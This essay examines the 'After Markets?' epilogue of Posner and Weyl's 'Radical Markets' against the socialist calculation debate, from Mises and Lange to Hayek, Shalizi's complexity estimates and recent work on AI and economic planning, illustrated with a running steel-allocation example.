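# The Epilogue of Radical Markets: Could Computers Replace Markets?

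## The book and the older dispute over markets and planning

In *Radical Markets* (2018), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Glen Weyl, an economist, propose to redesign many markets and create new ones. The book closes with an epilogue, "After Markets?", on whether computers could one day replace markets. Economists have argued about versions of that question since 1920 in the calculation debate, a dispute over whether a planned economy can allocate its resources rationally without market prices.

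Each of the five main chapters contains one proposal. Owners would set a price on their property, pay tax on that price, and sell to anyone who offered it. Voters would get a budget of credits and could buy extra votes on the questions they cared about most, at a steeply rising price. Ordinary people could sponsor migrant workers, and both would profit. Large investment funds could no longer hold stakes in rival firms within an industry. Digital companies would pay people for their data.

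All of this assumes that markets work well once the obstacles to them are removed. The University of Chicago Law School's *The Radical Benefits of a Truly Free Market*, an article on the book, describes the two men as "affirmatively pro-market" but worried about capitalism's tendency toward monopoly. In *Why Markets?*, his review of the book, the legal theorist Hanoch Dagan read it as starting from the premise that central planning is not a viable alternative. It is therefore surprising that the book closes with an epilogue on the end of markets.

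### Three tonnes of steel

In a price system, prices set by buying and selling guide what people make and who gets it. Under central planning, one authority decides these things by instruction. High taxes and strict rules are not planning in this sense. Pałka (2020), in *Algorithmic Central Planning*, explains the difference by analogy to a game: regulation sets the rules and redistribution corrects the results, while planning "gets rid of the game entirely." A fully planned economy would be one enormous firm in which everyone does what the manager says. The Soviet Union came fairly close. Its planners issued a plan, usually every five years, that set quantities for each sector, and state enterprises had to deliver them. But the Soviet bloc kept money, and people there still owned their personal belongings.

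A small example shows how prices allocate goods. Suppose two firms are competing for three tonnes of steel. Firm A can use its first tonne to produce value of 90, its second 60 and its third 30. For firm B the figures are 80, 50 and 20. At a price of 55 a tonne, A buys two and B buys one, because another tonne would cost either firm more than it brings in. That uses up the steel, and the total value is 90 + 60 + 80 = 230. Every other division produces less. One tonne for A and two for B gives 220, all three for A gives 180, and all three for B gives 150.

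Each firm compared its own figures with the price and didn't have to know anything about the other. A planner would need all six numbers to reach 230 by instructing the firms.

(The 230 is a sum of money values. It measures what buyers would pay, and when the buyers are households that depends on how rich they are as well as on how much they want the thing. Many socialists objected to markets on exactly this ground, but the calculation debate was mostly about something else.)

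### Mises on production without prices

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, conceded much to the planners. In the socialist society he imagined, the state hands out coupons for consumer goods, and people trade what they receive. A teetotaler swaps his beer for something else, one cigar comes to trade for five cigarettes, and money may well circulate. The administration can watch these trades and learn what people want more of. It can also see without calculation that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and it can decide whether it prefers the wine or 500 hectolitres of oil.

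The problem arises with production goods such as steel, coal, machines and factory buildings, which people want only for making other things. Under socialism the community owns them all, so nobody buys or sells them, and they have no prices. Mises gives the example of a railroad that would reduce the resources needed for transport but use up iron, coal, machinery and many kinds of labor to build. Judging whether the railroad is worthwhile requires adding these things up, but tonnes of iron can't be added to hours of work. Money prices make the sum routine by putting everything in the same unit. Without them, Mises thought, the authorities could still approve or reject the railroad, but they would be relying on "vague estimates".

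Mises argued that neither satisfaction nor labor could replace money as a unit for comparing goods. People can rank the things they want, he said, but cannot measure how much they want them. Marxists proposed counting hours of labor, but Mises objected that this could hide differences in the use of scarce materials. Suppose each unit of a raw material takes one hour to produce. A product made from two units and eight further hours of work takes ten hours in total, and so does a product made from one unit and nine further hours. The two are equal in labor, but the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. Labor also varies in quality, and Mises saw no way to convert skilled hours into unskilled ones except through market wages.

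In the steel example, this objection is that the firms could not calculate the six numbers the planner needs. Firm A calculates its figure of 90 from the selling price of its product and the cost of its other inputs. Without prices for production goods, A could not work out its three figures, so it could not report them to the planner.

Mises allowed two exceptions. The head of a household can oversee a simple process from beginning to end and judge it by eye. An economy in which nothing ever changed could keep repeating the pattern it inherited from the market. He considered the second case purely theoretical, since economic conditions change all the time and the transition to socialism would itself upset the old pattern.

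Mises also anticipated the obvious solution of letting state enterprises charge one another. If the coal syndicate sold to the iron syndicate, coal would have a price. He replied that a real price forms only when both syndicates own their means of production, in which case the system is no longer socialist. This is the weakest part of his argument. He shows convincingly that planners need some set of numbers to represent relative scarcity, but he mostly asserts the separate claim that only private owners can generate such numbers.

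### Lange's planning board

The Polish economist Oskar Lange challenged that separate claim. The earlier economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already given him part of an answer by describing an economy as a system of simultaneous equations, in which the unknowns are the prices at which supply equals demand for every good. In principle, a socialist state could find its prices by solving the equations. Friedrich Hayek, a younger Austrian economist, and the British economist Lionel Robbins replied that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice.

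Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, argued that nobody had to solve the equations on paper, because markets find prices by trial and error and a planning board could do the same. In his scheme, households buy consumer goods freely and the state owns the factories. The board announces a price for each input. Managers take the prices as given and must produce in the cheapest way, expanding output until the cost of one more unit equals its price. The board then raises prices where demand exceeds supply and lowers them where supply exceeds demand.

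Suppose the board starts steel at 40. Firm A and firm B each order two tonnes, which is one tonne more than exists. The board tries 70, and each firm orders one, leaving a tonne over. At 55 the orders come to three tonnes, which matches the supply. The board has found the right division by imitating a market. It saw only how much steel each firm ordered at each price, and never learned the six numbers it would need to divide the steel by instruction.

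Lange credited Mises with forcing socialists to take the problem seriously, and suggested that a future socialist state put up a statue of him in the hall of its planning board.

An obvious weakness in Lange's scheme is the managers' incentives. The economist Jacek Kochanowicz, introducing a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, reports that Hayek asked in 1940 what would motivate the heads of enterprises, what would stop them from cheating, and how many inspectors it would take to check their sums. If A's owner buys a third tonne at 55 and gets 30 out of it, the owner loses 25. Under Lange's rules, the state would bear that loss instead of the manager who bought the tonne, and the manager may have his own reasons for wanting a bigger plant.

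In a foreword to the same edition, Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist and a critic of the Soviet system, wrote that the Soviet government set 22 million prices. Soviet planning did not follow Lange's model, so its failures do not directly refute him. But a board using his method would have had to keep correcting about that many prices.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument from computation to knowledge. He wrote that if someone had all the relevant information about wants and resources, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. But nobody has it, because the facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people. Economists who wrote down equations and asked whether a planner could solve them had assumed that the planner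 already had this information, when obtaining it was the hard part.

Hayek was thinking mostly of humble knowledge. One person knows of a machine that stands idle half the week, and another knows of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. A shipper makes his living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty. Hayek granted that a panel of experts might be the best custodian of scientific knowledge, but he gave reasons why knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" is hard to collect. It goes out of date quickly, since much of running a business consists of small daily adjustments, such as turning to another supplier when one fails to deliver. It is also lost when turned into statistics. To compile a figure for steel, a statistical office has to lump together batches that differ in quality and location, and a particular decision may depend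 on those differences.

So the person on the spot has to make the decision. That person knows little about the rest of the economy, however, and prices supply what they need to know about it. In Hayek's example, someone finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and its users economize. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although almost nobody involved knows what started it. Hayek compared the price system to "a system of telecommunications" and the producer to an engineer who watches a few dials.

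The same thing happens with the steel if a third firm, C, appears with a use for one tonne worth 70. At the old price of 55, the three firms together want four tonnes, so the price rises to, say, 65. A then gives up its second tonne and C buys it, although A knows nothing about C. The total value rises from 230 to 240.

The textbook CORE Econ gives real-world evidence that prices can work this way. Sardine fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, became able to respond to the prices at different beaches. Prices along the coast then converged, and the recurring gluts and shortages all but disappeared. Fishermen and consumers benefited, but the dealers who had acted as middlemen did not. This is an easy case, since it involves one kind of fish on one coast. It supports Hayek's account of what prices do, but doesn't show whether anything else could do the same.

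Hayek claimed less than some of his admirers do. He said that markets probably never adjust perfectly, that prices work less well as they become more rigid, and that people were still far from making the best use of the price system. He was impressed that tens of thousands of strangers move in the right direction without an order from anyone. He also conceded that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same solution.

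This argument is weaker against Lange than against a planner who wants to collect every fact and solve the equations, because Lange leaves the managers in place with their local knowledge and asks them only for orders. Lange's problem is speed and detail. His board has to decide what counts as one good with one price, and it has to notice and react to every change. In a market, a seller with an odd lot of steel in an inconvenient town can name a price for it that afternoon.

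### The market as an old computer

Lange returned to the subject at the end of his life in a short essay, "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967. He wrote that if he were redoing his 1936 work, he would answer Hayek and Robbins, "so what's the trouble?" He argued that an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market could now be seen as "a computing device of the preelectronic age".

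He meant this fairly literally. A market starts with a set of prices, detects the gap between supply and demand, and adjusts the prices to shrink it, over and over. Although its working parts are people, it uses the same feedback principle as engineered devices such as thermostats.

Lange thought the market was a poor computer because it is slow, overshoots, and may never settle. He pointed to business cycles and to "cobweb" cycles, such as when farmers plant too much after a year of high prices and too little after the glut that follows. Testing prices in a market also affects real people. When the board in the steel example tries a price of 70, firms pay 70 and a tonne sits unused. A computer can try 40, then 70, then 55 in its memory without anyone gaining or losing from the wrong guesses.

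Lange's essay keeps a role for markets, although its famous phrase makes it sound like a case for abolishing them. He wrote that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, or would need one too expensive to build, and that the market had "a much broader working capacity". The socialist countries of his day already sold consumer goods through markets, and he saw no point in replacing those markets. Computers could forecast what people would buy, but the actual market would have to confirm the forecast.

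He thought computers were indispensable for long-term investment, because current prices reflect current conditions, which large investments change. Nobody wanted television sets before there was a television industry. For such decisions, planners could state a goal, such as the largest possible growth in national income, list the constraints, and have a computer work out "shadow prices". A shadow price is what one more unit of a resource would add to the goal. In the steel example, a fourth tonne would go to B and add 50, while losing a tonne would reduce A's contribution by 60. The shadow price of steel therefore lies between 50 and 60. Any market price strictly inside that range would divide the steel the same way as a computer that had the six numbers.

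Hayek's 1945 essay was about that proviso, which Lange did not discuss. He took Hayek and Robbins to be objecting that there were too many equations to solve. Faster machines are a good reply to that objection, but they do not supply the figures that go into the equations. Lange's 1936 scheme at least partly addressed this problem, since managers revealed some of what they knew each time they placed an order. A planner who replaces that back-and-forth with a computer calculation has to find out some other way that a second tonne is worth 60 to A and only 50 to B, and has to find out again when C turns up.

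## Posner and Weyl's argument that machines may one day do the market's work

Posner and Weyl start from the idea that a market is a kind of computer. The idea is close to Lange's, but they trace it to Mises. In Dagan's account of the epilogue, they weigh two explanations of why markets work (pp. 278–282). They accept Hayek's, that prices carry dispersed knowledge, but think one they find in Mises is more fundamental. In that explanation, any system that tries to put every resource to its best use faces a "computational nightmare", and the market "miraculously cuts through" it.

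This is a loose reading of Mises, who complained that planners would lack a common unit. Hayek and Robbins said planners would have too many equations to solve. A faster computer helps with that problem, but planners without a common unit still wouldn't know which calculations to do.

### A computer made of people

On page 283 Posner and Weyl write that the market is, in some sense, "a giant computer composed of these smaller but still very powerful computers". The smaller computers are human minds. Engineers would call this a distributed computer, in which many processors each solve part of a problem and exchange short messages. In a market the processors are people and the messages are prices. In the steel example, the only message either firm needed was the number 55. Posner and Weyl write on page 285 that markets "elegantly exploit distributed human computational capacity".

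The market, viewed as a computer, also needs a program, which is the law of property, contract and so on. Dagan reports that Posner and Weyl think people wrongly read Mises as showing that markets are natural. They answer on page 286 that human beings create markets, as judges, legislators and administrators, and can therefore "fix the bugs in the market's code". The five proposals in the main chapters are repairs of this kind.

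Suppose an owner would sell a plot of land for 100 and a builder would pay up to 130, but the owner holds out for 150. No sale takes place, and the plot stays with the person who values it less. If the market is seen as a computer, the owner has sent it a false message. Under the proposed tax on self-declared prices, an owner who declares 150 instead of 100 pays tax on the extra 50, which at a rate of 10% comes to 5 a year. Because exaggerating costs money, the messages should become more accurate. The voting proposal would let messages carry more information. On an ordinary ballot, a voter can only vote yes, vote no or abstain. If one vote costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine, the number of votes a person buys also shows how much they care.

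A hostile anarchist review, *when warmed over georgism becomes neoliberalism* (2019), accepts the picture of the market as a vast parallel computation but objects to having the state program it. The reviewer argues that people can build markets from the bottom up by free agreement, and that a state with the power to rewrite the rules of ownership will attract everyone who wants them rewritten in their favor. This objection seems fair, since the comparison to a computer justifies looking for flaws in the market but not trusting legislators to fix them.

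Posner and Weyl also accept that if the market is justified only because it computes the greatest good for the greatest number, then something that computed it better would be more justified. Dagan calls the end of markets the "logical end point" of valuing them this way. On that view, people's choices in a shop matter because they supply information for the computation, so nobody would need to choose if the information could come from elsewhere. The epilogue therefore fits the book better than it first appears to, since it applies the book's own standard to the market as a whole.

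### A Prius at the door

A planning machine, a computer system that allocates goods, would replace the price system. According to Dagan's summary of page 287, this becomes possible once the total capacity of digital computers exceeds that of human minds, which Posner and Weyl estimate will happen around the 2050s. Computers "would tell people what to produce", using rewards and sanctions where necessary, and distribute what people should consume. On page 289, the machines have learned the statistical patterns in human behavior and can allocate goods and jobs as well as people could choose them, or possibly better.

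Posner and Weyl's central example, on pages 290 and 291, is a person whose phone shows that they are physically active, often call their parents and like taking photos. Their Netflix account shows a taste for animated films and romantic comedies, and their searches show an interest in climate regulation. A Prius, Toyota's hybrid car, may turn out to be the car for them, and one could simply arrive at their door. Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a law professor, and Daniel Susser, who works on information science, quote the example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets* (2022).

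Preference inference means estimating what people want from records of their behavior. Posner and Weyl point out that Netflix and Amazon already do it. The machine doesn't need a theory of why someone who calls their parents would like a hybrid. It finds people with similar records and estimates this person's preferences from what those people did in similar conditions. If 700 out of 1,000 people with similar records picked a Prius when they needed a car, the machine can make a decent guess about the next one.

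On pages 292 and 293, Posner and Weyl imagine a future in which people have come to "accept goods and services sent to them by computer programs". They trust a collective intelligence made of "digital computation and dispersed human sensory perceptions". People still notice and react to things, but computers do the weighing and deciding that people used to do in the shop. Posner and Weyl conclude on page 293 that "market" may no longer be the right word for such an economy, and "central planning" may not be either.

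Posner and Weyl argue that markets would lose their main justification if computers overtook human minds and data could reveal people's preferences. They are unsure that computers will ever get that far, and they do not recommend this outcome. They mention "obvious dystopic risks" from constant surveillance, and Dagan notes that they leave it to science fiction writers to decide whether people in such a world would live more meaningful lives or lose the ability to do so.

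The Prius is a convenient example because it is a finished consumer good. The problem Mises raised concerned the steel in the car and the factory that made it. Knowing who would like a Prius doesn't settle how many to build, in which factory, or what else to give up for them. In Dagan's summary, the machine decides those things too, which requires a much bigger calculation than recommending a car.

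### A thousand years for one plan

Posner and Weyl judge whether machines are ready by comparing total digital capacity with total human capacity. This leaves out how quickly the work grows as the economy gets bigger. The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated this growth in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). He was writing about *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet scientists who hoped to compute the best possible plan.

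Shalizi used linear programming, the method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for industrial planning. The planner lists the quantities to be decided, gives each a weight for its value, sets out the limits, and looks for the quantities with the highest weighted total. The steel example is a linear program small enough to solve by eye. It has six quantities (the steel that goes to each of A's three uses and each of B's three), six weights (90, 60, 30, 80, 50 and 20), and limits of three tonnes overall and one tonne per use.

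For n quantities and m limits, the best methods Shalizi knew of need a number of steps that grows at worst in proportion to

(m + n)^1.5 × n^2 × log(1/ε)

where ε is the error the planner is willing to accept. If the number of limits rises in step with the number of goods, the work grows as n to the power 3.5. Ten times the goods then takes about 3,160 times the work, and a thousand times the goods takes about 30 billion times the work.

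The economist Alec Nove counted 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union of 1983, down to particular types of ball bearing. In 2012, good commercial software on a desktop computer could solve a problem with about that many quantities in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is of no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the two as different goods or it will get transport wrong. With a thousand locations, which Shalizi thought very conservative, there are 12 billion quantities, and computing a single plan would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

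Settling for a rough plan hardly helps. The formula depends on the error only through its logarithm, so allowing an error of one in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the computation. Calculating only the prices and letting firms trade at them, as a computerized version of Lange's board might do, doesn't help either. Shalizi wrote that, as far as anyone knew, finding the right prices is as hard as finding the plan.

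Shalizi also thought that real planning problems were harder than the formula implies, because linear programming assumes that the last unit of a good takes the same inputs as the first. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel whether it carries two passengers or two hundred, and a plan can't include half a flight. No general method efficiently solves problems with many such fixed costs. Shalizi added that markets also handle these costs badly and tend to produce monopolies where they are common.

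All this assumes that the planners have honest data and already know what weight to give every good. Shalizi granted both assumptions for the sake of argument, but didn't believe either would hold.

### Few inputs per product

Some of Shalizi's readers replied that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown planning to be feasible. His 1990 paper, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, presented a procedure for drawing up a balanced plan. The procedure's running time grows as N log N, where N measures the complexity of the economy. At that rate, going from 12 million goods to 12 billion multiplies the work by about 1,400 instead of 30 billion. In *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993), Cockshott and the economist Cottrell reexamined the whole calculation debate in light of advances in computing.

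Less computation is needed because most products need few inputs. A table showing how much of each of 12 million products goes into each of the others has 144 trillion cells. If the average product uses 100 inputs, only 1.2 billion of those cells contain anything, and a program can skip the rest.

The planner can then find the totals by guessing and correcting. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel (for machinery and props), and the plan calls for 100 tonnes of steel for final use. Making 100 tonnes of steel takes 50 tonnes of coal, and producing that coal takes another 5 tonnes of steel, so the steel total rises to 105 tonnes. That much steel takes 52.5 tonnes of coal, which raises the steel total to 105.25. The exact answer is about 105.26, and each round removes 95% of the remaining error, so the planner can stop after a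 few rounds.

Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, agreed that this works and pointed out that mathematicians had been doing it since the early nineteenth century. But he objected that it solves a different problem, because it adds up the inputs for a plan that somebody has already chosen. The procedure takes as given how much of everything to make, and it allows only one way of making each product. If one kind of furnace uses more coal and another more electricity, the better choice depends on what coal and electricity are worth elsewhere, which depends on all the other choices in the economy. Kantorovich started on linear programming because real factories faced choices like this. Shalizi called it "preposterously optimistic" to think that adding up was the hard part.

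He seems to be right about this. The furnace example raises the same problem as Mises's railroad, and a procedure that allows only one recipe per product leaves out the choice between recipes. Shalizi acknowledged that Cockshott had stated the full problem properly in later papers, but said those papers didn't discuss how much harder it is to solve.

Shalizi's own estimate of a thousand years is less certain than it looks, though. The power 3.5 comes from a guarantee that covers every linear program, and particular problems are often much easier. The simplex method, an older way of solving linear programs, can take exponentially long in the worst case but is usually quick in practice. Shalizi knew that his formula was an upper limit and asked what feature of real economies would let planners beat it. One candidate is that each product needs few inputs, but he doubted that this would be enough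 without further structure, because almost everything competes for the same labor. His doubt is reasonable, but the thousand years is still an extrapolation, and nobody had tried to solve the problem.

### What faster computers change

Shalizi reckoned that his one-second starting point already included about a decade of progress. So on his assumptions, a desktop computer of the early 2020s would take a thousand years, and a 2012 machine would have taken far longer. A computer a thousand times faster than the early-2020s desktop would finish in a year. The same desktop would also finish in a year with a better algorithm whose work grew as the power 2.5 instead of 3.5. A million of these desktops would finish in about nine hours if they could share the job without any loss.

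Shalizi estimated that computer speed would have to double steadily for half a century, until the early 2060s, before the 12-billion plan took one second. Posner and Weyl's date, the 2050s, is close to his only by coincidence, because they compared computers with brains rather than with a particular problem. If each product came in a million variants of place and time instead of a thousand, his date would move to the early twenty-second century and theirs would not change.

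Smaller plans are already easy to compute. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, simulated a system that would recalculate its plan every night, and found that ordinary hardware could easily handle 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. Producers would report how their input needs change with output, such as how much milk they need for one pound of cheese and for two, so the plan would not have to assume fixed proportions. The system still mainly adds up inputs, however, and 55,000 goods is less than half a percent of Nove's 12 million. Samothrakis wants to provide basic necessities this way and leave the rest to the market. Shalizi would not object in principle, since he wrote that planning works where the data are good, the goal is clear and the scope is limited, and that the possible scope grows with computing power.

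Brennan-Marquez and Susser go further and think computers will eventually match the market's computing power. They note that even Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist who opposes planning, accepts that AI would allocate goods better if it had perfect information. All three think the hard part is getting the information. They may well be right, but the computing problem isn't solved either. Results so far cover the totals for a chosen plan and the best plan for a limited list of goods, while a machine running a whole economy would have to find the best plan, or at least a good one, for all of it.

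The Prius example raises another problem of scale. A machine that sends particular goods to particular people seems to need a separate quantity for every pairing of a person with a product. Samothrakis counts a billion such quantities for only 100,000 people and 1,000 goods at ten levels of quality. Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, accuses an opponent of planning of inventing a problem by multiplying goods by consumers. That criticism is fair for an ordinary planned economy, where people choose from what is in the shops. The problem is harder to dismiss for the epilogue's machine, because it chooses for them.

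A planning system could shrink the problem by sorting people into groups with similar needs, as Samothrakis does. Or it could split the problem among programs running in parallel, with one for each household and others for factories. These programs would have to coordinate, because a tonne of steel that goes to one factory is not available to the next. Shalizi noted that each program then becomes something very much like a firm, and the mismatches between them resemble the disorder that planners hoped to abolish. The obvious remedy is for the programs to exchange information about how scarce things are, which is what prices already provide in a market.

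Trading in this way may even be faster. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell showing that when agents trade in pairs, the work needed to get close to equilibrium prices, at which supply matches demand, grows only as the square of the number of goods. A thousand times as many goods then takes a million times as much work, compared with 30 billion times as much for the central calculation. But the result depends on who trades with whom first, and it is not guaranteed to be the best available.

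In a planning machine built like this, millions of programs would exchange scarcity figures, while the people it served would never see a price or make a purchase. Posner and Weyl understandably hesitate over what to call it.

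## Whether a planning machine could learn what prices reveal

Programs that exchange figures on scarcity need a source for those figures. In the steel example, the calculation is trivial, but the planner still has to get the six numbers from A and B. Sinclair Davidson of RMIT University accepts that AI can ease the limits on how much information people can process, yet denies that this makes central planning viable. According to APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), however, Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu has asked whether AI undermines the best argument against a planned economy, which was that no planner could gather enough information.

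### Why B would exaggerate

Suppose the planner asks both firms what each tonne is worth to them and gives the three tonnes of steel to the highest reported values. B's second tonne is worth 50, but B reports 70. The planner therefore gives one tonne to A and two to B, expecting a total value of 90 + 80 + 70 = 240. The real total is 90 + 80 + 50 = 220, down from 230. B gets the extra tonne without paying for it, even though it was worth more to A. In the market, B would have had to pay 55 for that tonne and would have lost 5.

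Fernández-Villaverde (2020), in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence*, considers people's lack of incentive to reveal their preferences the barrier that AI cannot remove. In his own economics department at the University of Pennsylvania, for example, a planner assigns about 32 teachers to courses based on their requests. Finding the best assignment takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet. But a professor who wouldn't much mind teaching a large new course has no reason to admit it, because the extra work brings no extra pay, so he asks for a small class on an old topic.

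The department could let professors name a price for each course, much as Lange's managers respond to prices. Then a professor who thinks his colleagues hate large courses will ask for more than the least he would accept to teach one. He may even pretend to dislike such courses from the day he arrives, so that his colleagues later misjudge his preferences. More data would not solve this problem, since the people who supply the data know how the planner will use it.

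Economists know of rules that give participants a reason to report honestly. One is a Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others. Without B, A would use all three tonnes and produce 180. If B reports honestly and gets one tonne, A produces 150, so B pays 30 for steel worth 80 and gains 50. If B exaggerates and gets two tonnes, A produces only 90, so B pays 90 for steel worth 130 and gains 40. Exaggerating therefore reduces B's gain by 10, the same amount by which it reduces the two firms' combined value.

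Fernández-Villaverde concedes in a footnote that a mechanism like this might work for his department, but expects it to be far too complicated for anything larger. Hayek's question to Lange also applies here, because the charge deters B's manager only if the manager cares about the money, and a planner who charges firms for steel has brought back something close to a price. AI might still help design better rules. *Deep mechanism design* points out that real people are often short-sighted and may like equal shares even when contributions differ, so a designer may need to model how they behave.

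Markets don't guarantee honesty either. If A pretends to want only one tonne, the price has to drop below 50 before B will take the other two. At 45, A gains 90 − 45 = 45, whereas buying two tonnes at 55 gained it only 40. The total is 220 again. Buyers gain little from this when there are many of them and none can move the price much. Fernández-Villaverde admits that his department has too few people for a proper market. The same must be true of many specialized parts that only two or three firms buy, so his argument, though strong for wheat, is much weaker for those parts.

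### A use that nobody had found

Even honest firms can report only what they know. Suppose that after both firms have reported truthfully, B finds a new use for steel worth 100. Under the old plan, B puts its one tonne into that use, and the total is 90 + 60 + 100 = 250. Giving A one tonne and B two would yield 90 + 100 + 80 = 270. A price of 70 would have led to that division, because A would have given up its second tonne, worth 60, and B would have bought two.

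B could send the planner an update, but the harder question is why B looked for a new use. At the old price of 55, B bought one tonne and made a profit of 25. With the new use, it buys two tonnes at 70 and makes 180 − 140 = 40. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that advances in computing cannot replace this process of competitive discovery. In their view, a planner could not have collected the value of 100 beforehand, because it did not exist until someone tried the new use in the hope of profit and customers wanted the result. Profits and losses then separate the projects worth doing from the far larger number that are merely possible.

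The economist Lynne Kiesling distinguishes computation from economic calculation in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*. Computation processes data, while economic calculation, as she uses the term, means comparing what people would have to give up in each use of a resource, which depends on personal judgment. Data come from what people have already done based on such judgments. She quotes the researcher Stephen Phelan, who thinks a machine makes a poor entrepreneur because it doesn't care which outcome it gets until a human tells it what to care about.

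Megger (2025), in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, defends the same side but concedes one point. He thinks Mises was wrong to stress the lack of a common unit, since a program can work out what a set of resources could produce without one. His own objection is that a planner can't identify economic goods from a list of physical things, because what counts as the same good depends on what the owner wants from it. The same computer is a toy in one house and a tool in another, and owners can't always put what they want into words. Megger also argues, from Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof, that human judgment may not follow any algorithm, in which case no algorithm could run an economy. This argument seems to me the weakest part of the case, since a program can predict a choice without reproducing the thought behind it.

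Kiesling's argument is better. It shows that human wants have to enter the calculation somewhere, though not that they have to enter through buying and selling. Posner and Weyl's machine also relies on people to notice and react to things. In *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood reply to Boettke and Candela that advances in technology do affect whether planning is feasible. A machine might well find new uses for steel by itself, but it would also have to know that the new product is worth 100 and not 40, and even the future buyers may not know that before anyone has tried it. In a market, several people bet their own money on different guesses. A planner could pay for many trials too, but someone would have to choose which ones to fund and when to stop, and that person would probably have less to lose.

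### Learning without asking

Inferring people's preferences avoids the problem of people lying about them, because nobody has to be asked. It can also pick up tastes that people couldn't describe. The case for it is strong for things people buy repeatedly. Fernández-Villaverde himself grants that Amazon and Netflix have all the customer data they can handle. He contrasts them with a central bank, which had only 292 quarters of reliable figures on American output, consumption and investment from 1947 to 2019, a period in which the economy changed a great deal.

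The best records of what people want come from markets, which a planning machine would replace. Someone who buys a Prius shows that they prefer it to anything else they could have bought with the money. If the machine sends them the car instead, there is no record of that preference. The machine can record whether they drive the car or return it, but people may well keep a free car that they would never have paid for.

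The old records may also become a poor guide once the system changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique, and Fernández-Villaverde illustrates it with his flights to Boston. When his airline changed its upgrade rules, he became more likely to get a free upgrade and so less willing to pay for business class, but his earlier purchases could not have shown how much less. Replacing shops with deliveries would be a far bigger change. People would also learn what the machine responds to. If calling your parents brings a better car, some people will call more often to get one, so they can falsify their behavior much as they could falsify a report.

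New products are harder still, because the machine has no past choices to learn from. It would have little difficulty with a new hybrid car that resembles existing ones, but it would have struggled with the first hybrid. The machine could test a new product on a thousand households. This would often work, but a small trial can mislead a planner who applies its results to a whole country. For example, a shop can move its soda next to the till and measure how much more it sells. If every shop in the country did the same, prices and diets would also change, and the trial in one shop would not have measured those effects.

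Sensors can record how much coal a furnace burns, but producers' costs are harder to observe. The cost of using a tonne of steel is the value of what somebody else would have made with it, and that often leaves no record. From the purchases at a price of 55, the machine can infer that A's second tonne is worth at least 55 to A and that B's second is worth at most 55 to B. It can't infer that the actual values are 60 and 50. If a tonne of steel goes missing, the machine can identify three uses worth at least 55 but can't determine which one to drop. Records from a day when the price was 70 would show that A's second tonne is the one to give up, because each firm bought only one tonne that day. The machine therefore learns about producers from changes in prices, even though it is supposed to make prices unnecessary.

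The planning machine could ask the firms instead, but that brings back the problem of firms lying. *Artificial Intelligence inspired methods for the allocation of common goods and services*, which presents a planning system for such goods, acknowledges that its model leaves out the case of a production unit that persistently misreports its capacity.

### Know-how that moves to headquarters

Producers know some things that they can't fully put into words. Hayek's followers see this tacit knowledge as a reason to leave decisions to the people who have it. But machines can now learn some of it from examples. *Labor as Capital* describes AI firms that ask a company for recordings of its best customer service workers, so that a chat assistant can imitate how they solve problems. The company can then spread those skills to all its other workers.

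In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) built an economic model of what follows. A chain of cafes with a headquarters and local managers illustrates the model. Each manager can put in effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. She will try harder if she owns the oven, because she could then run the cafe alone if she fell out with headquarters. As long as the knowledge stays in her head, the oven is useless to headquarters without her, so headquarters gains nothing by owning it. It is therefore better for her to own the oven, which leaves her in control.

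If AI can record what she knows, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the oven, and can coordinate all the cafes. She has less reason to try hard, but coordination may more than make up for it. With two managers, central ownership is certain to be better in the model when

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the unmultiplied value that she could obtain alone. If α is 0.2, coordination has to make her extra effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

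AI also increases the number of cafes that headquarters can keep track of. For N cafes, of which headquarters can handle K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafes and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle 25 of them needs a λ above about 4.8. One that can handle all 100 needs only about 1.2. (Central ownership may also win below these thresholds. The formulas give the point beyond which it must.)

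Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to companies that centralized long before today's AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in more staff and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases show that central managers can use more local knowledge than Hayek's essay suggests. But Mrs. Fields bought its butter at a market price and knew from the labor market what an hour of work cost. It would also have lost money if its system had given bad instructions. A planner for the whole economy has no outside market from which to get prices or measure its losses.

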